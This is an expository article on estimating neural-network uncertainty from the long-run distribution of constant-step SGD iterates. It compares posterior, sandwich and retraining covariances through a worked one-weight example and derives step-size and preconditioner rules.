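# Estimating neural network uncertainty from the long-run distribution of training iterates

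## Why the fluctuations of a training run carry information about uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training searches for weights that make its outputs fit a data set. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a random part of the data. Because of this randomness, if the steps never shrink, the weights keep moving within some region instead of settling on fixed values. Under certain conditions, the extent of that region shows how far the data leave the weights undetermined. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) turned this observation into a method for estimating uncertainty.

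### The training run as a Markov chain

Write θ for the weights and N for the number of observations. Training minimises an average loss,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ),

in which ℓₙ(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ fits observation n. A common choice is

ℓₙ(θ) = −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) − (1/N) log p(θ).

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the outcome yₙ observed for input xₙ. The second contains the prior p(θ), a probability distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing the data.

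The exact gradient of L requires a pass through all N observations. SGD draws a minibatch instead, a random subset S of B observations, and makes the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ĝ(θₜ), with ĝ(θ) = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓₙ(θ) over the observations n in S.

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and the weights θₜ after step t are an iterate. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the difference between the two on any one step is the gradient noise. Near a minimum of the loss L, the curvature matrix J holds the second derivatives of L and so gives the rate at which the full gradient grows with distance from the minimum. The matrix C is the covariance, near the same minimum, of the gradient of a single observation's loss. Averaging over B observations divides this covariance by B, so the gradient noise has covariance of about C/B, apart from a correction for sampling from a finite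 data set (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

One example, small enough for arithmetic by hand, recurs throughout. It has a single weight.

- The curvature J is 1. One unit away from the minimum the full gradient is 1, two units away it is 2, so the pull back towards the minimum equals the distance.
- The per-observation gradient variance C is 4. At the minimum the individual gradients average to zero, but a typical one is about 2 in size, some positive and some negative.
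- The data set has N = 1,000 observations, which fixes the amount of evidence about the weight.
- The prior is negligible: its contribution to the gradient is effectively zero, and the data alone determine the weight.

Estimating a mean fits this description. Take the loss ℓₙ(θ) = ½(xₙ − θ)² and observations xₙ with variance 4. The gradient for one observation is θ − xₙ, and the SGD update becomes

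θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) θₜ + η x̄,

where x̄ is the mean of the current minibatch. Each iterate is a weighted average of the previous iterate and a few freshly drawn observations. The path by which the run reached θₜ plays no part, and this is the defining property of a Markov chain. Nor is there any value at which the run could come to rest. At the minimum the full gradient is zero, but the minibatch mean still misses the overall mean by some amount, and the next step carries the weight away again. Far from the minimum the pull is much larger than the noise and the run heads inwards. Close to the minimum the pull is weak, noise and pull come into balance, and the weight moves around the minimum indefinitely.

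In that second phase the iterates follow a stationary distribution, a distribution π over weights that one more training step leaves unchanged:

if θₜ ~ π, then θₜ₊₁ ~ π.

Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, proved that exactly one such distribution exists when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero) and the step size is below 2 divided by an upper bound on the curvature. The influence of the chain's starting point decays exponentially, and the size of its oscillations is of the order of √η. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves the same kind of result for a decentralised version of the algorithm, with the same form of limit on the step size. The distribution is centred on the minimum for a quadratic loss, as in the running example, but for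 other losses Dieuleveut and colleagues found a gap between the centre and the minimum that is proportional to the step size.

More recently, Seo (2026) proved a sharper theorem about the shape of the distribution in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*. For small step sizes, the distribution is close to a Gaussian around the minimum, with covariance proportional to η. After division by √η, the distance between the two distributions is at most a constant times √η, and Seo constructed a case in which the error is that large. The theorem allows dependence between the noise on successive steps, but it requires that the noise not change with the position of the weights. Estimating a mean meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not, and their losses are generally not strongly convex. For networks, these theorems can therefore guide expectations about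 what happens near one minimum but cannot guarantee it.

Decreasing the step size to zero removes the long-run distribution of the iterates. In the mean example, a step size of 1/t makes the iterate the plain average of all minibatch means so far, which converges to the overall mean. With a constant step size η, the iterate is an average dominated by roughly the last 1/η minibatches, and it keeps fluctuating however long the run lasts. Decreasing step sizes are the traditional choice in optimisation because they make the iterate converge to a single point, but they also suppress the fluctuations that could be used to estimate uncertainty.

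The contrast is visible in language model training. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with a learning rate that stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly. The loss stays high during the constant phase and falls sharply during the drop. To explain this, they compare the loss surface to a river valley. The weights bounce between steep hillsides while the learning rate is high, and settle towards the river once the rate drops. While bouncing, the weights also move slowly downstream. Estimates of uncertainty from the iterates can therefore be misleading, because the run has not reached a stationary distribution along the river, and the spread in that direction reflects unfinished training.

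### Uncertainty about the weights and noise in the outcomes

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Outcomes may be random even for someone who knows the process perfectly, as with a coin toss, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the predictor may lack knowledge of the process, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% with little confidence because data are scarce. As *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, uses the term, someone who knew the true outcome probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities favoured no single outcome. Uncertainty about a network's weights is epistemic.

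Suppose a network predicts the chance of rain on two days. Day A resembles many days in the data, and every set of weights compatible with the data gives a 50% chance. Day B has an unusual pressure pattern, and half of the compatible sets of weights give 90% while the other half give 10%. Averaged over the compatible weights, the chance is 50% on both days, so if rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 on both. On day A, all of this variance comes from noise in the weather. On day B, the noise contributes 0.09 and disagreement between the sets of weights contributes 0.16.

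A single trained network outputs 50% for day A. For day B it outputs either 90% or 10%, depending on its random initialization and minibatches, so it appears more certain about the day with less evidence. Its output is a single probability that represents the randomness of the weather, and it cannot also represent uncertainty about that probability.

More data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which all training inputs are of one type and the prediction concerns another. Further observations of the first type leave the uncertainty unchanged, no matter how many are added, but in the noiseless version a single observation of the second type eliminates it. Similarly, more days like A may not reduce the uncertainty about day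 B.

### From many sets of weights to a prediction

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about the weights by the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data 𝒟, a prior and a likelihood:

p(θ | 𝒟) = p(𝒟 | θ) p(θ) / p(𝒟).

To predict an outcome y for an input x, one draws M sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_M from this distribution and takes the mean of their predicted probabilities, the predictive average:

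p(y | x, 𝒟) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ).

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) observe in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that ordinary training in this scheme amounts to using a posterior with all its probability on one point. Replacing the true posterior with this one is harmless if the true posterior is narrow and predictions hardly vary across it. They argue, however, that modern networks usually have many different weight settings that fit the data about equally well but disagree on new inputs.

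One consequence concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a binary outcome a predictor with stated probability p̂ is calibrated if

P(y = 1 | p̂ = q) = q for every q,

so that it rains on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast. Networks are often overconfident by this standard, and Wilson and Izmailov see the main cause in the choice of one set of weights where many were possible. Averaging over the disagreement pulls a forecast such as the 90% for day B back towards the middle. It does not preserve the difference between day A and day B, however, since both averages are 50%. Anyone who needs that difference must keep the individual predictions as well.

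The iterates of a constant-step run are a cheap source of different sets of weights. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, used them in this way, on the reasoning that a high constant learning rate keeps SGD exploring the set of good solutions. Successive iterates are nearly identical, though, and a thousand of them may hold no more information than a handful of independent draws. The autocorrelation time τ is the number of steps that carry about as much information as one independent sample. For a single quantity followed along the run, with correlation ρₖ between values k steps apart,

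τ = 1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

A run of T steps is then worth about T/τ independent samples. In *Statistical inference using SGD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) averaged stretches of a run and discarded d iterates between stretches. They estimated that the correlation between neighbouring averages falls exponentially in ηd, where η is the step size, so halving the step size doubles the necessary gap. If the step size decreases towards zero, the gap grows without bound. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue for constant steps on this basis in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*.

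A sampler that barely moves can also appear to perform well. Negrea and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of samplers on a matrix factorisation problem. An automatic criterion had selected the smallest available step size, 10⁻¹⁰, for several of the methods. Those chains started at the best-fitting parameters and essentially stayed there. Their prediction error was low because the starting point predicted well, but their iterates held no information about uncertainty.

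### What the spread measures, and what it does not

The iterates move more widely when the weights are more uncertain, because J and C affect both. If individual observations push a weight in conflicting directions, then C is large, and another data set from the same source would have had its minimum somewhere else. The same conflict makes the minibatch gradients noisy. If the loss is flat in some direction, then J is small there, the data constrain the weights only loosely, and the pull that brings an iterate back towards the minimum is weak. The bootstrap, a closely related statistical method, draws new data sets from the existing one, refits the model to each and measures uncertainty by the variation among the fits. Similarly, a minibatch is a small resample of the data, and an SGD step is a small part of a refit. Li and colleagues proved, for well-behaved convex losses, that averages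 of SGD iterates recover the covariance the bootstrap estimates, but only "after proper scaling".

The need for scaling is the central difficulty of the approach. The spread of the iterates depends on J and C, which describe the data and the model, but also on the step size and the batch size, which the person running the training chooses for speed and memory. Lavie and colleagues describe the ratio η/B as an effective temperature in the simplest cases, meaning that the weights move more when it is higher. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports measurements in networks without nonlinearities, where the peak diffusion of the weights during training grew about linearly with the step size and with 1/B.

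The problem in the running example is that N does not appear in the update rule. Suppose the data set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 observations with the same variance of 4. Uncertainty about the mean, measured as a standard deviation, falls by a factor of ten, but the SGD iterates fluctuate as widely as before if the step size and batch size stay the same. Conversely, doubling a small step size roughly doubles the variance of the iterates, even though the data have not changed.

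Other ways of producing varied networks have a similar weakness. Young derived that when the separately trained networks in an ensemble fit their training data perfectly, their disagreement equals the randomness of their starting weights. A training setting determines the scale of this disagreement.

Samplers designed for Bayesian inference avoid the problem in principle, because they use a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, recommend this approach for neural networks. Plain SGD has whatever stationary distribution its settings produce, and Mandt and colleagues tune those settings to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. *Twin-Boot* (2025), which proposes a resampling method instead, argues that such tuning is principled only if the learning rate precisely matches the local curvature, and few people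 training a large network ever compute that curvature. The alternatives to tuning are to rescale the iterates afterwards, as Li and colleagues do with their averages, or to alter the algorithm.

Each of these remedies assumes a target width, and the running example has two candidates. One is the width of the posterior, and the other is the width given by the sandwich covariance J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N, which describes how the fitted weight would vary over repeated data sets. They differ because the example's curvature is 1 and its gradient variance is 4, whereas under a correct probability model the curvature and gradient variance would be equal in large samples.

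## Deciding which distribution the iterates should follow

The right width for the distribution of iterates depends on the question. Suppose a weather service has trained a network on ten years of records. A forecaster who accepts the model and the prior, and wants to know which weights are plausible given those records, needs the posterior. A scientist who wants to know how the fitted weights would have differed with a different ten years of records from the same climate needs the sampling distribution of the fitted weights. An engineer who retrains the network on the same records every night, and wants to know how much the forecasts change from run to run, needs the distribution over retrained networks, which reflects only the random start and the random minibatches. These distributions generally have different widths, so the choice has to come before tuning the step size.

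### The posterior and the sampling distribution

With the loss L defined as before, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). Close to the minimum θ̂ the loss is approximately quadratic,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂),

and putting this into the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance J⁻¹/N. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem turns the approximation into a limit. As N grows, the posterior and the Gaussian assign nearly the same probability to every set of weights, and the largest difference between them goes to zero. The prior drops out because its share of the loss shrinks as 1/N.

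Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the theorem still holds when the model is wrong. Let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss on unlimited data. No weights in a wrong model reproduce the true distribution of the outcomes, but θ* comes closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. The posterior still narrows around θ*, and its covariance is still approximately J⁻¹/N. The proof requires a prior density that is continuous and positive near θ*, a log likelihood that is nearly quadratic there, and a posterior with almost all its probability within a distance of order 1/√N from θ*.

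Small models meet these conditions more easily than networks do. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews an error bound for finite data sets that is small when p³/N is small, where p is the number of weights. A network with 1,000 weights would need far more than a billion observations for p³/N to be small. With less data, the Gaussian may still be a fair approximation, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

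The sampling distribution has a separate derivation. At the fitted weights the gradient of the loss is zero, so a first-order expansion around θ* gives

0 = ∇L(θ̂) ≈ ∇L(θ*) + J (θ̂ − θ*), and hence θ̂ − θ* ≈ −J⁻¹ ∇L(θ*).

The gradient ∇L(θ*) is an average over N independent observations, each contributing a gradient with covariance C, so its covariance is C/N. Multiplying this by J⁻¹ on both sides gives the sandwich covariance, J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N. The posterior covariance contains no C, because the shape of the loss on the observed data determines it completely, however much the gradients vary between observations.

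The equality of C and J under a correct model, which makes this omission harmless, follows from a short calculation. Write g for the gradient of log p with respect to θ. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives

∇² log p = ∇²p / p − g gᵀ.

Averaging both sides over outcomes drawn from p turns the first term on the right into the integral of ∇²p, which is zero because the total probability is 1 for every θ. The average curvature of −log p therefore equals the average of g gᵀ, or J = C. The argument fails if the outcomes come from a distribution other than p, since the first term no longer has to be zero.

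The running example has this defect, because its loss is, up to a constant, the negative log likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1 and not 4. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model, with a general variance in place of 4, to show how far apart the two widths can be. With N = 1,000,

- the posterior variance is 1/1,000 = 0.001, a standard deviation of about 0.032;
- the sandwich variance is 4/1,000 = 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.063.

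A 95% interval from the posterior extends 0.062 to each side of the fitted weight, but over repeated data sets it would contain θ* only about 67% of the time. If the observations had variance ¼ instead, the same interval would be twice as wide as necessary and would contain θ* in more than 99.9% of data sets. More data would not correct the coverage in either case, because the posterior variance and the sampling variance of the fitted weight both shrink as 1/N, so their ratio stays the same.

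In a model with many weights, the posterior can be too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. Suppose two weights both have curvature 1, but their gradient variances are 4 and ¼. The posterior standard deviation is then half the correct value for the first weight and double the correct value for the second.

### When the loss is not a log likelihood

Multiplying a loss by a constant w leaves its minimum where it was. The curvature becomes wJ and the gradient covariance becomes w²C, so

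(wJ)⁻¹/N = J⁻¹/(wN), while (wJ)⁻¹ (w²C) (wJ)⁻¹/N = J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N.

Multiplying the loss in the running example by 10 reduces the first variance from 0.001 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.004. *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (Tamano and Tomo, 2025) proves the general result, including for losses with a penalty on large weights.

When the loss is a negative log likelihood, its scale has a meaning. For example, a squared-error loss multiplied by w corresponds to a Gaussian model with variance 1/w, which can be compared with the data. Many other losses correspond to no such model. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a distribution proportional to prior × exp(−w × loss) is an ordinary posterior only if the loss is a negative log likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. The squared difference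 between a forecast probability of rain and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, is not such a loss, because no choice of scale and data-only term makes the implied probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1 for every forecast. A network trained on that loss may forecast well, but the width of J⁻¹/N then doesn't come from a probability model. Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026) conclude in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that J⁻¹ is not a coherent target for losses without such a model, and they recommend the sandwich covariance, which remains valid.

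Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, choose w so that the resulting distribution carries as much information, in large samples, as a bootstrap of the fitted weights. In the running example, w = ¼ gives a variance of exactly 0.004. With several weights, however, a single w usually cannot match the sandwich covariance. Tamano and Tomo point out that it can do so only if C is proportional to J. In the two-weight example, a rule in Bochkina's review, w = tr(JC⁻¹J)/tr(J), gives w = 2.125. At N = 1,000 both weights then get a variance of 0.00047, although the sandwich variances are 0.004 and 0.00025.

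Tamano and Tomo therefore take samples from the distribution at any w and correct them by subtracting the centre, multiplying by a matrix that converts the one covariance into the other, and adding the centre back. In the running example with w = 1, the matrix is the number 2. The correction needs estimates of both J and C, which are hard to obtain for a large network.

### Whether a posterior should have the sandwich width

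A Bayesian can object that the posterior was never meant to describe repeated data sets. The service has one set of records and has to decide today whether to issue a flood warning. It needs probabilities given those records, and other records it might have collected are irrelevant to the decision. McAlinn and Takanashi set out the formal argument that a person must update by Bayes' rule if their preferences between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms of rational choice and their plans made before seeing the data have to agree with their choices afterwards. The sandwich covariance has no such justification as a description of belief.

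The argument is sound for someone whose beliefs the model expresses. In the running example, that person would have to believe that the observations have variance 1, and anyone who looked at 1,000 observations with variance 4 would stop believing it. Müller (2013) showed in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* that when the model is wrong, decisions about θ* generally turn out better, on average over data sets and in large samples, if one replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance.

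The logarithmic score measures the gain. Suppose the stated distribution for θ* is a Gaussian with variance v, centred at the fitted weight, and the penalty is minus its log density at the true θ*. The squared error averages 0.004, so the expected penalty is ½ log(2πv) + 0.004/(2v). Raising v from 0.001 to 0.004 lowers the expected penalty by 0.81, so the geometric mean of the density at the true value rises by a factor of about 2.2.

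Another Bayesian response is to fix the model. In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he has no plans to use robust standard errors (the square roots of the sandwich variances) because he would model clustering and unequal variances directly where they matter. In this example, he would change the assumed variance from 1 to 4. The loss then becomes (xₙ − θ)²/8, J and C both become ¼, and the posterior variance rises to 0.004 without any correction.

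Repairing the model also corrects the predictive variance, which the sandwich barely changes. A new observation has a variance of about 4.004 around the fitted mean, but the wrong model predicts 1.001 with the posterior width and 1.004 with the sandwich width. Both values are far too low because nearly all the error is in the assumed noise rather than the weight. The sandwich therefore greatly improves an interval for the mean here but does little for predictions of outcomes.

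If the repair isn't feasible, the sandwich is still useful only if θ* is worth estimating. Freedman, in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), objects that the correction hardly matters when the model is nearly right, and may give an accurate interval width for a meaningless parameter when the model is badly wrong. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) traces the worry back to Halbert White, an early proponent of the sandwich formula, who wrote in 1982 that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". The objection is strongest in economics, where a coefficient often represents a causal effect. A network's individual weights rarely mean anything, and θ* matters because it gives the lowest average loss that training could have settled near. If that loss measures what the user cares about, θ* is reasonable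 to estimate even though the model is wrong.

The bagged posterior, which Bochkina reviews, is a compromise that averages the posteriors from many resampled data sets. If each data set is as large as the original, the covariance is the sum J⁻¹/N + J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N, or 0.005 in the running example. This covariance is cautious when the model is badly wrong, but when the model is correct, it doubles the variance for no benefit.

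### Variation between retrained networks

In the running example, retraining to convergence always produces the same weight, because the loss has one minimum and the data are fixed. The variance over retrained models is therefore zero, even though the data leave the weight uncertain by 0.004. A network's loss has many minima, and retraining from a new starting point can lead to a different one. The direct way to measure this variation is to train many networks, as in a deep ensemble. Some researchers also treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior.

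Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found a way to calculate the variation instead. They study networks whose prediction is an average over m neurons,

ŷ(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ σ(x, θⁱ),

where θⁱ holds the parameters of neuron i and σ is the output of one neuron. SGD moves every neuron with a step size of α/m, so m steps make up one unit of training time. Since the prediction averages over many neurons with independent random starts, the randomness largely cancels in a wide network. As m goes to infinity, the collection of neurons follows a deterministic path through training. At a large but finite width, the prediction deviates from this limit by an amount of order 1/√m. An earlier central limit theorem described the limiting deviations only as the solution of a random evolution equation. The 2026 paper proves that they are Gaussian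 with mean zero and gives their covariance explicitly.

For a prediction at input x after training time t, with batches of B observations, the variance satisfies

m · Var ŷ(x) → Var f(0, θ₀) + (α²/B) ∫₀ᵗ Var(rₛ gₛ) ds.

θ₀ is a neuron's random initial parameters. The function f(s, w) measures how much the final prediction at x would change if slightly more neurons had parameters w at time s, so the first term is the effect of the random initialization. In the second term, rₛ is the error of the infinitely wide network on a random training example (x′, y′) at time s, and gₛ is the average of ∇f(s, ·) · ∇σ(x′, ·) over the network's neurons. Their product is the influence of that example on the final prediction, and the integral adds up the resulting noise over training.

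At the end of training the influence of a neuron is simply its output, so f(t, w) = σ(x, w). The earlier values follow from a backward transport equation, which carries this final function back along the paths of the neurons:

∂ₛ f(s, w) + α E[ rₛ ∇f(s, w) · ∇σ(x′, w) − gₛ σ(x′, w) ] = 0.

The expectation is over training examples. The first term inside it accounts for the neuron's own movement. The second accounts for the neuron's effect on the others, since a change in one neuron changes the network's error, which affects how every other neuron trains. Solving the equation backward from time t to time 0, separately for each input x, gives the variance.

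Descours and colleagues tested the formula on noisy observations of y = x³, with a single input between −1 and 1. They trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons each as a benchmark, for 20,000 steps with batches of 20. The formula requires the training path of an infinitely wide network, so they substituted the path of one with 10,000 neurons, and repeated the calculation with 16 such networks to see how much the substitution mattered. The predicted variance matched the benchmark well across the 25 inputs they checked, and varied moderately between the 16 runs. They solved the equation on a grid over a neuron's two parameters. A neuron with 100 inputs would have about 100 parameters, and a grid of that dimension is impossible to compute, so the method does not yet replace ensembles for practical networks.

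The theorem assumes two layers, squared-error loss and an output averaged with the factor 1/m. The activation must have bounded derivatives of every order, which rules out ReLU because of its kink at zero. The neurons must be initialized independently from a distribution with bounded range, which the Gaussian initialization in the experiment does not strictly meet. Training time stays fixed as the width grows, so the result describes a network at a chosen time rather than the stationary distribution of a long run.

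Each step also uses a fresh, independent observation, so two runs differ in their data as well as their starts. The variance over runs therefore includes both the effect of retraining and part of the sampling variability. To isolate the effect of retraining, one could draw with replacement from the fixed data set, which the assumptions permit. The variance would then fall as 1/m while the number of observations stayed the same, so very wide networks of this kind would agree almost perfectly, however little data they had. Agreement between retrained networks shows that training is reproducible, but the uncertainty about what another data set would have produced can still be large.

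| Target | Covariance | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | J⁻¹/N in large samples; 0.001 in the running example | Decisions by someone who accepts the model and prior | Wrong width for θ* if the model is wrong; arbitrary width if the loss is not a log likelihood |
| Sampling distribution of the fitted weights | J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N in large samples; 0.004 in the running example | Intervals that hold up over repeated data sets | θ* may not be the quantity of interest, and the noise model stays wrong |
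| Distribution over retrained networks | No general formula; for predictions of wide two-layer networks, the limit above divided by m; zero in the running example | Checking whether a result depends on the random start and minibatches | Can be small when the data say little |

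## Setting the step size of plain SGD so that its spread is right

To give the iterates a chosen spread, one can write their variance as a function of the step size and solve for the step size. For one weight, this takes a few lines of algebra. For many weights, a single step size can usually set only the overall size of the spread, not its shape, so the theory also covers preconditioners, which scale the update differently in different directions.

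### One weight

Suppose the loss near its minimum θ̂ is quadratic with curvature a, and write c for the per-observation gradient variance. A minibatch of B observations, drawn with replacement, has gradient noise εₜ with mean zero and variance s² = c/B. The minibatch gradient is a(θₜ − θ̂) + εₜ, so the distance from the minimum follows

θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ = (1 − ηa)(θₜ − θ̂) − η εₜ.

Each step multiplies the old distance by 1 − ηa and adds fresh noise. The noise is independent of the old distance, so the two variances add. In the stationary distribution the variance V is the same before and after a step:

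V = (1 − ηa)² V + η² s², and hence V = η s² / (a(2 − ηa)).

The formula holds for ηa between 0 and 2. Above 2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, and the run diverges. Solving for the step size that produces a target variance V gives

η = 2aV / (s² + a²V).

In the running example with B = 16, the noise variance s² is 4/16 = 0.25. Matching the posterior variance of 0.001 requires η = 0.002/0.251, or about 0.008. Matching the sandwich variance of 0.004 requires η = 0.008/0.254, or about 0.0315.

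The step size also determines how long the run must be. Iterates k steps apart have correlation (1 − ηa)ᵏ, which gives an autocorrelation time of 2/(ηa) − 1 steps. At the posterior step size this is 250 steps. One pass through 1,000 observations takes 62.5 minibatches of 16, so an independent sample requires four passes at the posterior step size and one at the sandwich step size. Wang and colleagues prove that with many weights the same formula holds for the slowest direction, with the smallest curvature in place of a.

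When ηa is small, the 2 in the denominator dominates and V ≈ ηs²/(2a). The step size for a target V is then 2aV/s², which gives 0.008 and 0.032 in the example. The second value makes the variance only 1.6% too large.

The difference between the small-step rule and the exact formula matters a great deal with large minibatches. At B = 500 the noise variance is only 0.008, so the steps must be large to reach the sandwich variance. The small-step rule gives η = 1.0, but the exact formula gives 0.667. At η = 1.0 the factor 1 − ηa is zero, so each iterate is the mean of the latest minibatch. Its variance is 4/500 = 0.008, twice the target. In general, the small-step rule for the sandwich variance is η = 2B/(aN), which makes the variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − B/N). With 10% of the data in each minibatch, the variance is 11% too large.

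Drawing each minibatch without replacement multiplies the noise variance by (N − B)/(N − 1), and at B = 500 the exact step size becomes 0.9995. The simple rule 2B/(aN) is almost exactly right here because it ignores both this reduction in noise and the effect of large steps, and the two errors cancel. Correcting only the noise variance in the simple rule would give a step size of 1.998, just below the point of divergence, and the variance of the iterates would be 4, a thousand times the target. All of these figures assume that each step draws its minibatch independently.

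### Many weights in continuous time

Mandt and colleagues treat the general case by replacing SGD with a process in continuous time. They make four assumptions.

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C(θ)/B. The central limit theorem supports this, since a minibatch gradient is an average over many observations.
2. The matrix C(θ) is nearly constant over the region that the iterates visit.
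3. The steps are small enough for a continuous-time process to approximate the sequence of updates.
4. The iterates stay where the loss is approximately quadratic, and its curvature matrix J is positive definite, so that the loss rises in every direction.

The result is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a pull towards a centre that grows in proportion to the distance:

dθ = −ηJ(θ − θ̂) dt + (η/√B) C^(1/2) dW.

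Time t counts training steps, C^(1/2) is a matrix square root of C, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Over a short time dt the pull changes the covariance Σ of the weights by −η(JΣ + ΣJ) dt, and the noise adds (η²/B)C dt. In the stationary distribution these changes cancel, so

ΣJ + JΣ = (η/B) C.

The distribution is Gaussian and centred on the minimum. For one weight its variance is ηc/(2aB), the small-step formula again. For several weights, in coordinates that follow the eigenvectors of J, with curvatures λᵢ, the solution is

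Σᵢⱼ = (η/B) Cᵢⱼ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

If the model is correct, then C = J and the solution is Σ = (η/2B) I, where I is the identity matrix. The iterates then spread equally in all directions, unlike the posterior, whose covariance is J⁻¹/N, and no single step size can correct this mismatch.

Mandt and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, which for two Gaussians with the same centre and D weights is

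KL = ½ ( N Tr(JΣ) − log det(NJ) − log det Σ − D ).

Here Tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(JΣ) = η Tr(C)/(2B). Because Σ is proportional to η/B, log det Σ equals D log(η/B) plus a constant. The part of the divergence that depends on the step size is then ½(ηN Tr(C)/(2B) − D log(η/B)), and its minimum is at

η* = 2BD / (N Tr C).

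For the running example, this gives 2 × 16/(1,000 × 4) = 0.008, as before. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016) first published the rule in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*.

The compromise can be poor. Take the earlier pair of weights, with curvature 1 and gradient variances of 4 and ¼, and set B = 16. The posterior variance is 0.001 for both. At the optimal step size of 0.0151, the iterates have variances of about 0.0019 and 0.00012. The first is nearly twice the target, and the second is between eight and nine times too small. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to the stationary distribution, raises the optimal step size to 0.068. The first variance is then 8.5 times the target and the second about half of it. This direction mainly penalises parts of the posterior that the iterates rarely reach, while the original direction mainly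 penalises iterates where the posterior density is very low.

A preconditioner H in place of the step size removes the conflict. Mandt and colleagues show that

H* = (2B/N) C⁻¹

makes the stationary distribution equal to the posterior under the four assumptions. A diagonal version, with entries 2B/(N Cₖₖ), amounts to a separate step size for each weight. In the two-weight case these are 0.008 and 0.128, and both variances come out at 0.001. For the sandwich covariance, Negrea and colleagues give the preconditioner (2B/N) J⁻¹, which shrinks the distance to the minimum at the same rate in every direction. They estimate that an independent sample then costs one pass through the data.

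Negrea and colleagues also make the continuous-time argument more rigorous by proving that, as the data set grows, the suitably rescaled path of the iterates converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The loss need not be convex, but its derivatives must satisfy certain moment conditions and the fitted weights must converge. The step size must also shrink as N grows, so for iterates with a spread of order 1/√N, the minibatch's share of the data must shrink to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case above in which the minibatch held half the observations.

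In practice C is unknown. Mandt and colleagues estimate it during training from the gradient of one observation, ĝ₁, and the gradient of the minibatch that contains it, ĝ_B:

Cₜ = (1 − κₜ) Cₜ₋₁ + κₜ (ĝ₁ − ĝ_B)(ĝ₁ − ĝ_B)ᵀ,

with a weight κₜ that decreases over time. The estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/B, about 6% for minibatches of 16, which is easy to correct. Keeping only the diagonal costs little more than an ordinary training step.

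They tested the three versions on real data, using linear regression to predict wine ratings and protein structure, and logistic regression to classify image pixels as skin or not. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted distribution of the iterates and a Gaussian approximation of the posterior. A divergence of zero means a perfect match.

| Data set | N | B | One step size | Diagonal H | Full H |
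|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (11 features) | 4,898 | 100 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Protein (8 features) | 45,730 | 100 | 1,000.9 | 678.4 | 1.8 |
| Skin (3 features) | 245,057 | 10,000 | 0.471 | 0.921 | 0.005 |

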